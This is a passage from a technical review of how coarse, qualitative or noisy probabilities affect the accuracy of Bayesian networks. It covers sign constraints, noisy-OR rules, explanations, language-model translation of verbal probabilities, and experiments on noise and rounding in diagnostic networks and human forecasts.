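| Oesophageal cancer | 100 | 0.291 | 0.277 | |
| Oesophageal cancer | 500 | 0.067 | 0.064 | |

The signs helped at every sample size, but modestly. Judging by how quickly the error fell as the samples grew, they helped about as much as five extra cases would have, both at a sample of 20 in the first network and at a sample of 100 in the second. The signs were also certain to be correct, because the networks that generated the records satisfied them.

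Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, tested the idea on five real data sets, using 1 to 50 training cases. They took the signs from common knowledge and earlier publications without looking at the data. For example, heavier cars do fewer miles to the gallon. At nearly all sample sizes, the network with signs predicted at least as well as the same network without them.

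Survival after breast cancer surgery was the exception, and it showed the risk of relying on a judgement that doesn't fit the data. The researchers had assumed that older patients were less likely to survive, but in the records both young and old patients had a high chance of survival. Their networks performed worse than a simpler classifier, and even than a program that always guessed the most common outcome.

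Altendorf and colleagues also questioned the constrained estimate. When the records contradict a sign, as in the example with 0.48, it makes the cause irrelevant, although the expert said that it matters. They therefore tried requiring a minimum gap between the rows. On some data sets this helped when there were very few cases, but the networks with a gap learned less from additional cases.

Part of the benefit comes from averaging rather than from expert knowledge. Feelders (2012), in *A new Parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences*, extended the method to variables with more than two ordered values and tested it with every sign reversed. At small sample sizes, the estimates made with the wrong signs were still better than the raw estimates. Reversed signs force a program to average many rows, which removes some of the noise in small samples.

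Feelders then gave every method ordinary smoothing, which adds one imaginary case to each cell of the table. Correct signs still helped a little. Wrong signs helped only with 5 or 10 cases per row, and they did harm even in small samples when the true influences were strong. On real data about house prices and body mass, the gains from signs were too small to be statistically significant. An engineer with few records should therefore smooth the estimates first and expect signs to add a small improvement in accuracy.

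Feelders and van der Gaag also expect experts to accept a network more readily if it obeys the signs, because it won't give a doctor a lower probability of disease when a symptom is worse. These measures of error don't capture that advantage.

Later methods build on the same constraints. *Learning from incomplete data in Bayesian networks with qualitative influences* handles records with missing values. The standard procedure fills in these values using its current estimates, re-estimates the tables and repeats. One version of the new algorithm applies the signs in every round, and another reduces computation by applying them once at the end. *Learning Bayesian network parameters from small data sets* (2017) combines expert constraints with data in a further optimisation step and reports better results than most earlier methods, including the constrained estimate.

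### Choosing the form of a table

When neither the records nor an expert can fill a large table, a builder can use a formula instead, such as the noisy-OR, which needs one number per cause. It belongs to a family of models in which each cause that is present takes effect with its own probability, independently of the others, and a logical rule determines the outcome from the causes that took effect. The outcome occurs under the noisy-OR if at least one cause takes effect, and under the noisy-AND only if every cause does.

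Three causes allow 256 such rules, but builders rarely use any except these two because they can't easily foresee how a rule will behave. Van Gerven, Lucas and van der Weide (2008), in *A generic qualitative characterization of independence of causal influence*, propose choosing a rule by the signs of its influences and synergies. The expert says which signs the table should show, and the builder looks for a rule that produces them. Lucas had earlier worked out the signs for rules built up from pairs of causes, and this paper extends the method to any logical rule.

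For two causes with strengths a and b, and no other way for the effect to happen, the definitions of the signs give:

| Rule | Influence of each cause | Additive synergy | Product synergy, effect present | Product synergy, effect absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one (noisy-OR) | + | − | − | 0 |
| Both (noisy-AND) | + | + | 0 | − |
| Exactly one | Can reverse | − | − | + |

Under the noisy-OR, for example, the effect has probability a + b − ab when both causes are present and 0 when neither is, so the additive synergy is (a + b − ab) + 0 − a − b = −ab. If the effect in the second row can also have other causes, the zero in that row becomes "+", which fits the earlier example of flammable material and an ignition source.

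The original fire alarm matches the third row in every column. But with strengths of 0.99 and 0.85, the rule gives the alarm a probability of 0.16 when both causes are present, and the true probability is 0.5. Matching the signs therefore rules out unsuitable forms but does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

The second alarm, which tampering hardly ever disables, is close to a noisy-OR. The noisy-OR formula gives 0.9985 for both causes together instead of 0.995. It gets one sign wrong, because it makes fire and tampering independent given a silent alarm, although each should make the other more likely. An engineer who mainly cares about alarms that sound might accept this error.

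Van Gerven and colleagues illustrate a less common rule with two drugs for a serious illness. Either drug can save the patient, but the patient dies if both take effect. If neither works, the patient survives only if the illness doesn't cause the body to fail. The illness causes failure with probability 0.9, and the drugs work with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. The illness then lowers the chance of survival by 0.9 without treatment and by 0.25 with both drugs, and its sign is "−" whichever drugs the patient takes. The first drug raises a sick patient's chance of survival from 0.10 to 0.37 when given alone, but lowers it from 0.64 to 0.57 when added to the second. No noisy-OR or noisy-AND can reproduce this reversal, though the correct rule still needs only three numbers.

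### Explaining a numerical answer

Users of a finished network may want to know why it returns a particular figure. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) began by asking people to think aloud about problems. In one problem, Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze, either because he is getting a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking next door.

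Most people answered easily, and almost entirely without figures. A cold was about as likely as not after the sneeze, less likely after the paw prints and more likely again after the barking. Henrion and Druzdzel's own probabilities for the example give the same pattern:

| Harry learns of | Sign for cat | P(cat) | Sign for cold | P(cold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.10 | | 0.08 |
| Sneezing | + | 0.53 | + | 0.52 |
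| Paw prints | + | 0.82 | − | 0.27 |
| Barking | − | 0.62 | + | 0.45 |

Some people had reasoned from one event to the next, as the sign-propagation algorithm does. Barking means there is a dog, which explains the paw prints, so a cat is less likely. An allergy is then less likely too, so a cold becomes a more likely explanation for the sneezing. A program can print this chain beside the final probability of 0.45. It can read the signs from the numerical tables and calculate the overall direction where two paths conflict.

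More often, people compared complete stories. In one, Harry has a cold and the dog made the prints. In the other, there is also a cat, and Harry has an allergy but no cold. Comparing only these two stories puts the probability of a cold at 0.41, close to the exact 0.45. The shortcut fails badly when someone overlooks a likely story. If Harry never thought of the cat, he would be sure he had a cold.

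Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, also puts probabilities into words and prints the numbers in brackets, as in "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy". It uses adjectives such as "unlikely" for events and adverbs such as "commonly" for the strength of causes. Users can choose among several translations from numbers to words or supply their own, even for a single event.

Elsaesser and Henrion found in 1990 that the difference between two probabilities predicted how people worded comparisons, such as "slightly less likely than", better than the ratio did. This is a problem for rare events, because a rise in the probability of a fire from 0.001 to 0.01 would sound slight even though it makes the fire ten times as probable.

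The think-aloud study supports the choice of these two styles, since people already reason in both ways. It doesn't measure whether the explanations help someone understand or correct a network. Elsaesser tested explanations of Bayesian reasoning in 1988, but only for one hypothesis and one observation.

### Language models and verbal probabilities

Language models offer another way to turn an expert's words into a network. In *QUITE*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) built test questions from 30 small networks in fields such as medicine and car insurance. They wrote out every row of the networks' probability tables in English, once with percentages and once with phrases such as "almost no chance". They usually chose the phrase whose value in a survey of more than 100 people was closest to the probability. A model must work out a probability from these statements and some observations.

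They tested two main approaches. In one, the language model does the whole calculation. In the other, a model translates each sentence into ProbLog, a programming language for probabilities, and a separate program does the arithmetic. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on a scale from 0 to 1, where an unusable answer counts as 0.5.

| Method | Error with percentages | Error with phrases |
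|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.326 | 0.341 |
| Small model trained to translate, plus solver | 0.244 | 0.319 |

When the problems gave probabilities as percentages, the translator and solver got 54.5 per cent of answers exactly right, against 37.1 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. The language models working alone did worst on reasoning from effects to causes and on explaining away, neither of which was especially hard for the solver. Most of the translator's failures came from misreading the long descriptions of the tables. When Schrader and colleagues supplied correct translations of these descriptions, the translator and solver got 87 per cent of answers right.

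Current language models are far stronger than those of 2024, so these error rates are out of date. But even a better model can't recover information that the phrases leave out. In one of the data set's examples, a probability of 0.02 becomes "almost no chance", and 0.01 would probably get the same phrase. Those are the priors of tampering and fire in the fire network. A program that read both as 0.02 and had every other figure right would give fire a probability of 0.54 after the alarm and tampering 0.46, which reverses their true order.

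## How much accuracy is lost: the experiments

Treating 0.01 and 0.02 as the same number reverses the order of fire and tampering, but in another network it might change nothing. To find out, a builder can make a coarser copy of a network with full numerical tables, run the same cases through both, and compare the answers. Researchers have published tests of this kind since at least 1984, with results ranging from almost no loss of accuracy to the loss of more than half of all correct diagnoses. Much of the variation comes from how the coarse copy handles small probabilities and how the researchers score an answer.

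### Ranks against numbers in a car that won't start

In 1994 Henrion and colleagues ran their car network both with numerical probabilities and with ranks. The network has nine named faults, such as a bad battery or an empty tank, and three "leaks" that stand for all the causes it leaves out. A mechanic can check up to ten findings, from the gas gauge to the alternator. For each of the twelve faults, the team set every finding to its most likely value, then dropped the findings one at a time, starting with the most expensive to check. This gave 116 cases, all with an engine that didn't start.

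The numerical network gave every fault a probability. In the rank version, the program picked the faults with the lowest rank and divided a probability of 1 equally among them. Each version's score was the average probability it gave to the true fault across the cases.

With ε = 0.1, the two versions scored nearly the same however many findings the mechanic had. One finding left an average of seven faults tied for the lowest rank, and ten findings left 1.2. As findings were added, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.47 in both versions. It went no higher because some of the faults can't be told apart in this network.

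The original faults were very rare, so the team made them more common by multiplying their prior odds by up to 1,000:

| Odds multiplied by | Average prior | Largest prior | Ranks compared with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | About equal |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.010 | About equal |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.048 | About equal |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.091 | About equal |
| 300 | 0.089 | 0.231 | Clearly worse |
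| 1,000 | 0.214 | 0.500 | Clearly worse |

Accuracy starts to fall when the largest prior passes 0.1, the value of ε. A fault with a prior above 0.1 has rank 0, which means it isn't disbelieved even before the mechanic has looked at anything. This is probably the main reason accuracy falls, although the team didn't test it. They concluded that ranks suit most machines and electronic devices, and perhaps areas of medicine where every disease has a prior below 1 per cent.

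The near-tie may make the ranks look more accurate than they are. With a moderate number of findings, they scored slightly higher than the numerical probabilities they came from. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the scoring method favours putting all the probability on the likeliest fault. Suppose the findings leave two faults with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A program that reports those figures scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A program that puts everything on the first fault scores 0.70, because it is right 70 per cent of the time and scores 1 whenever it is.

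In a study from the same year, Darwiche and Goldszmidt avoided this problem by comparing the order of the faults. They used a similar car network with six faults. The engine failed to start in every case, and they tried all eight combinations of three other findings: whether the gas gauge read empty, whether the lights worked and whether the engine turned over.

With ε = 0.2, ranks and probabilities gave the same order in all eight runs, apart from ties. In one run, the fuel pump, alternator and battery tied for first place, which leaves a mechanic with three parts to check. With ε = 0.02, the order was wrong in three runs. In each, the gauge read empty and an empty tank was the most probable fault, but the fuel pump ranked first. This happened because a smaller ε makes each rank cover a wider range of probabilities. In four rows of the table for whether the engine starts, "starts" and "doesn't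 start" both had rank 0.

The two methods agreed less well on the strength of belief than on the order. Also with ε = 0.02, the rank network classified the fuel pump as faulty in four runs where the exact probabilities, converted to ranks at the end, did not settle whether it was. This would seldom affect a mechanic who only wants to know what to check first, but one who replaces every part the program classifies as faulty would replace some pumps unnecessarily.

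Henrion's team wanted tests on a wide range of networks, because the car model has few loops and only short chains, and inference with ranks becomes overconfident in long chains. They next investigated why such rough inputs had done so well.

### Noise in networks for liver disease

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, report a study of liver and bile diseases that they first presented in 1996. Experts had graded how often each disease causes each finding, on a five-point scale, for an older program. The team converted these grades into probabilities and extracted three networks, covering two, three and four diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They had too few real patients for the test, so they generated artificial ones from the full network. For each patient they revealed the findings in five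 stages, from the first complaints to biopsy results.

They then added random noise to the probabilities. The program converts each probability to its base-10 log odds, adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and converts the result back. With σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which would turn 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29, and the prior for fire from 0.01 into 0.09 or 0.001. The change in the prior for fire is as large as the disagreement between the two engineers about the $100 ticket.

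The team added noise with σ = 1, 2 and 3 separately to the priors, the leaks and the links (the chance that a disease causes a finding). They made ten random copies of each of the three original networks for each combination of σ and type of probability. Including the originals, this gave 273 networks and 291,200 runs. With all the findings entered, the original networks assigned the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. Noise always lowered this average, but even very large errors lowered it only modestly.

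Noise in the link probabilities reduced accuracy the most, and the loss was among patients who had a disease. In the fire network, for example, smoke is 90 times as probable with a fire as without one (0.9 against 0.01). An error that raises the 0.9 can increase the ratio to 100 at most, while an error that lowers it to 0.5 reduces the ratio to 50. On average, then, errors in the links weaken the evidence for a disease, so the program misses more cases.

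*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996), the full journal version of the study, also reports tests of other kinds of coarseness. Converting the experts' grades to probabilities in very different ways made only a modest difference. Reducing four levels of severity ("absent", "mild", "moderate" and "severe") to "absent" and "present" had no significant effect. The network's performance fell modestly when patients had a disease it didn't cover.

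Henrion and colleagues offer two explanations for the small losses. One is that the exact posterior is often near 0 or 1, where noise changes it little. Halving the prior for fire from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the probability of fire after smoke from 0.48 to 0.31. After smoke and the alarm, the same error lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96. A doctor with a full set of test results usually has a posterior near 0 or 1 too.

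Their other explanation is that noise doesn't affect the score if it leaves the program's average answer unchanged. Suppose patients with certain findings have a disease 70 per cent of the time. A program that always answers 0.7 scores 0.58. A program that answers 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half also averages 0.7 and also scores 0.58.

### The dispute over the yardstick

This explanation is correct, but it also shows a problem with the score. The two programs earn the same score even though one can be worth half as much as the other to the person using it. Suppose a caretaker can buy the ticket that pays $100 if there is a fire, this time for $50, when the true probability of fire is 0.7. With the steady program she buys every time and gains $20 on average. With the erratic one she buys only when it answers 1, which is half the time, so she gains $10 on average.

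The Brier score does distinguish the two programs. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The steady program scores 0.21 and the erratic one 0.30. Henrion and colleagues concede that their measure isn't a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

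Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, add two objections. The first is that an average over patients hides what happens to each patient, a point they credit to Veerle Coupé and Linda van der Gaag. The second is that a doctor also needs the probabilities of the rival diseases. A true disease with a probability of 0.4 ranks first if its closest rival has 0.2, but not if the rival has 0.5.

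A repeat of the noise experiment used Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for diagnosing eleven liver diseases. The average probability of the true disease rose with more noise, probably because noise raises small priors on average. For example, with σ = 1, a prior of 0.01 is about as likely to become 0.09 as 0.001, and those two values average 0.046. For individual patients, noise changed the order of the diseases.

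They therefore counted the patients for whom the most probable diagnosis was the correct one. They tested eight medical models, Hepar II and seven they had built from public data sets. For each patient, the program learned the tables from all the other patients, added noise and made a diagnosis. In every model, noise with σ below about 0.2 reduced accuracy only slightly, but larger amounts reduced it more. An error of that size can turn a probability of 0.8 into anything from about 0.72 to 0.86, so the networks tolerate the imprecision of a careful expert but not errors of a factor of ten.

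The direction of the errors also mattered. Overconfident noise, which pushes large probabilities up and small ones down, reduced accuracy the least, and underconfident noise, which pulls them towards each other, reduced it the most. Onisko and Druzdzel speculate that this may be why people tend towards overconfidence. A simpler explanation for the result may be that accuracy was measured by counting correct diagnoses, which depends only on which disease ranks first. Raising the top disease's probability further seldom changes the ranking, while bringing the probabilities closer together often does. Overconfidence can do more harm when a decision depends on the size of a probability, as when a caretaker pays $98 for a ticket because a program turned 0.9 into 0.99.

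In Hepar II, noise in the tables for laboratory tests and diseases reduced accuracy more than noise in the tables for the patient's history or physical examination. A builder can use this to decide which tables most need an expert's time. Onisko and Druzdzel know of no other team that has pursued the question. However, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) had already re-examined adding noise to log-odds in *Another Look at Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Imprecise Probabilities*.

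Counting correct diagnoses can also be misleading when one condition is much more common than the others. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) deleted variables from eight medical networks. In most of them, the percentage of correct diagnoses barely changed even with nearly all the variables gone, because the networks then named the most common condition every time. If a cancer affects one person in a million, a program that never diagnoses it is right 99.9999 per cent of the time.

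The researchers switched to the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. A useless program scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A network for heart recordings of unborn babies fell from 0.94 to 0.83 when they removed the most informative 20 per cent of its variables, and to 0.64 when they removed 40 per cent. The measure depends only on how a program ranks patients, so a scheme without numbers could in principle score 1.

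Removing 10 per cent of the variables, removing 20 per cent of the arrows, or reversing 70 per cent of the arrows did little harm to most of the eight networks. After each change the program relearned its tables from the data, which repaired part of the damage. Based on the two studies, Onisko and Druzdzel advised builders to concentrate on getting the diagram right and worry less about precise figures. This advice is encouraging for qualitative schemes, which keep the diagram.

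A builder whose network leads to a decision can instead measure whether the decision changes. Van der Gaag and Coupé (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis for threshold decision making with Bayesian belief networks*, calculate how far each probability can move before the recommended decision changes. After smoke, the recommendation is to buy a $30 ticket if the prior for fire is above 0.0047. The two engineers' priors, 0.01 and 0.001, are on opposite sides of that threshold, so their disagreement changes the decision. Priors of 0.01 and 0.05 would both lead to buying the ticket.

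### Rounding, and the trouble with zero

Adding noise simulates an expert who gets the figures wrong, but a short list of grades introduces a different error by making different figures the same. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, a 2011 workshop paper, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded all 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II to fewer and fewer levels and counted correct diagnoses among 699 real patients. With eleven levels, every probability becomes 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

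| Levels | Share of probabilities equal to 0 | Accuracy, plain rounding | Accuracy, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5% | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 11 | 19% | 0.295 | 0.582 |
| 6 | 28% | 0.219 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.230 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.136 | 0.546 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.100 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.161 | 0.479 |

Plain rounding to eleven levels halved the number of correct diagnoses. The last column gives the results after replacing every zero that rounding had produced with a tiny probability, such as 0.001, and subtracting the same amount from the most likely outcome in the row. With this change, rounding to eleven levels led to about nine fewer correct diagnoses among 699 patients than using the unrounded probabilities. The results were similar whether the tiny probability was 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01.

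Rounding to zero does so much damage because Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities. Suppose 4 per cent of patients with a certain disease have itchy skin, and rounding turns the 0.04 into 0. A patient who itches and has nine other signs of the disease is then given zero probability of having it, and no later test result can raise that probability, because zero times anything is zero. Rounding 0.44 to 0.4 is also an error of 0.04, but it changes the odds by only about a tenth.

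The fire network fails even more completely. With eleven levels, the probabilities of fire, of tampering, of smoke without a fire and of an alarm without a cause all become 0. Smoke is then impossible, and when the caretaker sees some, the program has to divide zero by zero. Changing the zeros to 0.001 (and rounding 0.85 up to 0.9) gives these answers:

| Evidence | P(fire), exact | P(fire), rounded | P(tampering), exact | P(tampering), rounded |
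|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Smoke | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Alarm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Alarm, no smoke | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Smoke and alarm | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |

The answers for fire are surprisingly good, partly by luck. The prior for fire and the chance of smoke without one both went from 0.01 to 0.001, so their ratio stayed the same. The answers for tampering are much worse. In the original, tampering is 200 times as probable as an alarm going off for no reason (0.02 against 0.0001), but here the two are equally probable. After the alarm, the program gives about equal probability to a fire, tampering and no cause at all. Smoke still explains away tampering, but tampering is no longer the best explanation before smoke is observed.

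Onisko and Druzdzel call the effect of rounding minimal once they had dealt with the zeros, which is fair for eleven levels. At two levels, where every probability is either tiny or nearly 1, accuracy drops from 0.595 to 0.479, or about 81 more patients with a wrong diagnosis. That is a real loss, though a remarkably small one for a model whose only grades are "almost certainly" and "almost certainly not". With 101 levels, the program's four most probable diseases include the right one for 84 per cent of patients, compared with 74 per cent with two levels.

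Three smaller networks built from public medical data showed the same pattern. Coarsening the scale had done less harm in an early test on MYCIN, a rule-based medical program. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper reported in 1984 that they could cut its certainty scale from 1,000 steps to five before its performance noticeably suffered. But MYCIN's certainty factors are not probabilities, so a zero may not have the same effect there.

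Ranks avoid the problem with zero, because a smaller probability gets a higher rank. The tests on Hepar II also differ from the experiment with 32 verbal algebras, which couldn't combine smoke and the alarm properly. In Hepar II only the inputs were coarse, and the program calculated with them exactly, whereas in the algebras every intermediate result had to be one of eight grades. An expert who will only choose from a short list therefore reduces accuracy much less if a program converts her choices to nonzero numbers before calculating.

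Engineers have since used this tolerance to save computing power. Tschiatschek, Reinprecht and colleagues found in *Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters* (2012) that even large cuts in precision did not significantly reduce the accuracy of networks that sort cases into classes. Such networks can therefore run on small devices that store each number in a few bits. This work continued in *Bounds for Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters*, which gives best and worst cases for the accuracy, and in *On Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters* (2015).

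### Rounding human forecasts

All these experiments rounded a model's inputs, whereas people who write "likely" in a report round the final probability. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy this loses, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. A typical question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

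The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into a few grades, replaced each numerical forecast with the midpoint of its grade, and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. Two grades represent phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three represent low, medium and high confidence, and seven represent a list of phrases like Kent's. "Superforecasters" are the 2 per cent of forecasters who did best each year.

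| Grades | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official phrases (2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal grades | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Three equal grades | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% | 55% |
| Two equal grades | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% | 142% |

The figures are increases in error, calculated question by question. Rounding to seven grades raises ordinary forecasters' error by only 1.9 per cent, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Better forecasters lose more accuracy from rounding. The huge percentages for superforecasters come from questions on which their error was already close to zero. If someone says 0.02 and the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal grades changes the forecast to 0.07 and raises the error to about 0.005, which is more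 than ten times as large but still small.

The official list does much better than seven equal grades because its end grades are narrow. It uses "remote" for 1 to 5 per cent and "almost certain" for 95 to 99 per cent, so rounding moves a forecast of 0.02 only to 0.03. As in Hepar II, most of the accuracy is lost near the ends of the scale. With seven equal grades, superforecasters' error rose by 86 per cent on average for forecasts in the two outermost grades and by 2 per cent for forecasts near a half. Jeffrey Friedman noted, in comments published by the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, that gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

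The forecasters as a whole were less skilled at the extremes. Rounding their forecasts in the two most extreme of the seven grades slightly improved their scores under a rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. Some of them had evidently said 0 or 1 too readily. This supports the worry about false precision, but only for those two grades. In the other five, rounding made the forecasts worse under both rules.

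The researchers also estimated how many grades of probability each person could use before further detail stopped improving accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. People with more skill, more practice or an hour's training in probability tended to have a higher number. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

The experiment probably understates how much accuracy is lost by using words, because nobody had to interpret any. The calculation treated each rounded forecast as the middle of its grade, while a real reader has to guess what number a word stands for. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. But they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they would have to give numbers, and people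 who forecast in words might think differently. Friedman and colleagues could not test that with their data.

Members of the same team returned to the subject in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), which also discusses the old objection that one-off events have no probabilities.

### Why rounding hurts forecasts more

Diagnosis usually requires only ranking the possible explanations correctly. The doctor or mechanic acts on the most probable one, which is often so far ahead that rounding leaves it in first place. A forecaster is scored on the probability itself, so any change to it affects the score. Part of the difference between the diagnostic and forecasting results therefore comes from how accuracy was measured. If Onisko and Druzdzel had scored Hepar II's probabilities with the Brier score, rounding to two levels would probably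 have looked worse than it did.

An error in one probability can also affect a prediction more than a diagnosis. Suppose the engineer thinks smoke accompanies 70 per cent of fires, when the true figure is 90 per cent. If the caretaker asks how likely smoke is in a fire, the program gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. If she has seen smoke and heard the alarm and asks how likely a fire is, it gives 0.976 instead of 0.981, because the wrong figure is only one of several used in the calculation. In 1996, Henrion and colleagues warned that networks for prediction might be more sensitive to such errors than their diagnostic networks.

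The protection comes from having a lot of evidence, so it doesn't extend to a diagnosis made from a single clue, or to every number in a large network. Chan and Darwiche (2002) point out in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* that small changes in a network's probabilities can sometimes change an answer a great deal, even in realistic cases. When the alarm has sounded and there is smoke, one engineer's program gives a fire a probability of 0.98 and the other's gives 0.84, and either is high enough to justify evacuating the building. With smoke alone, the programs give 0.48 and 0.08, so the caretaker has to find out which engineer is right.
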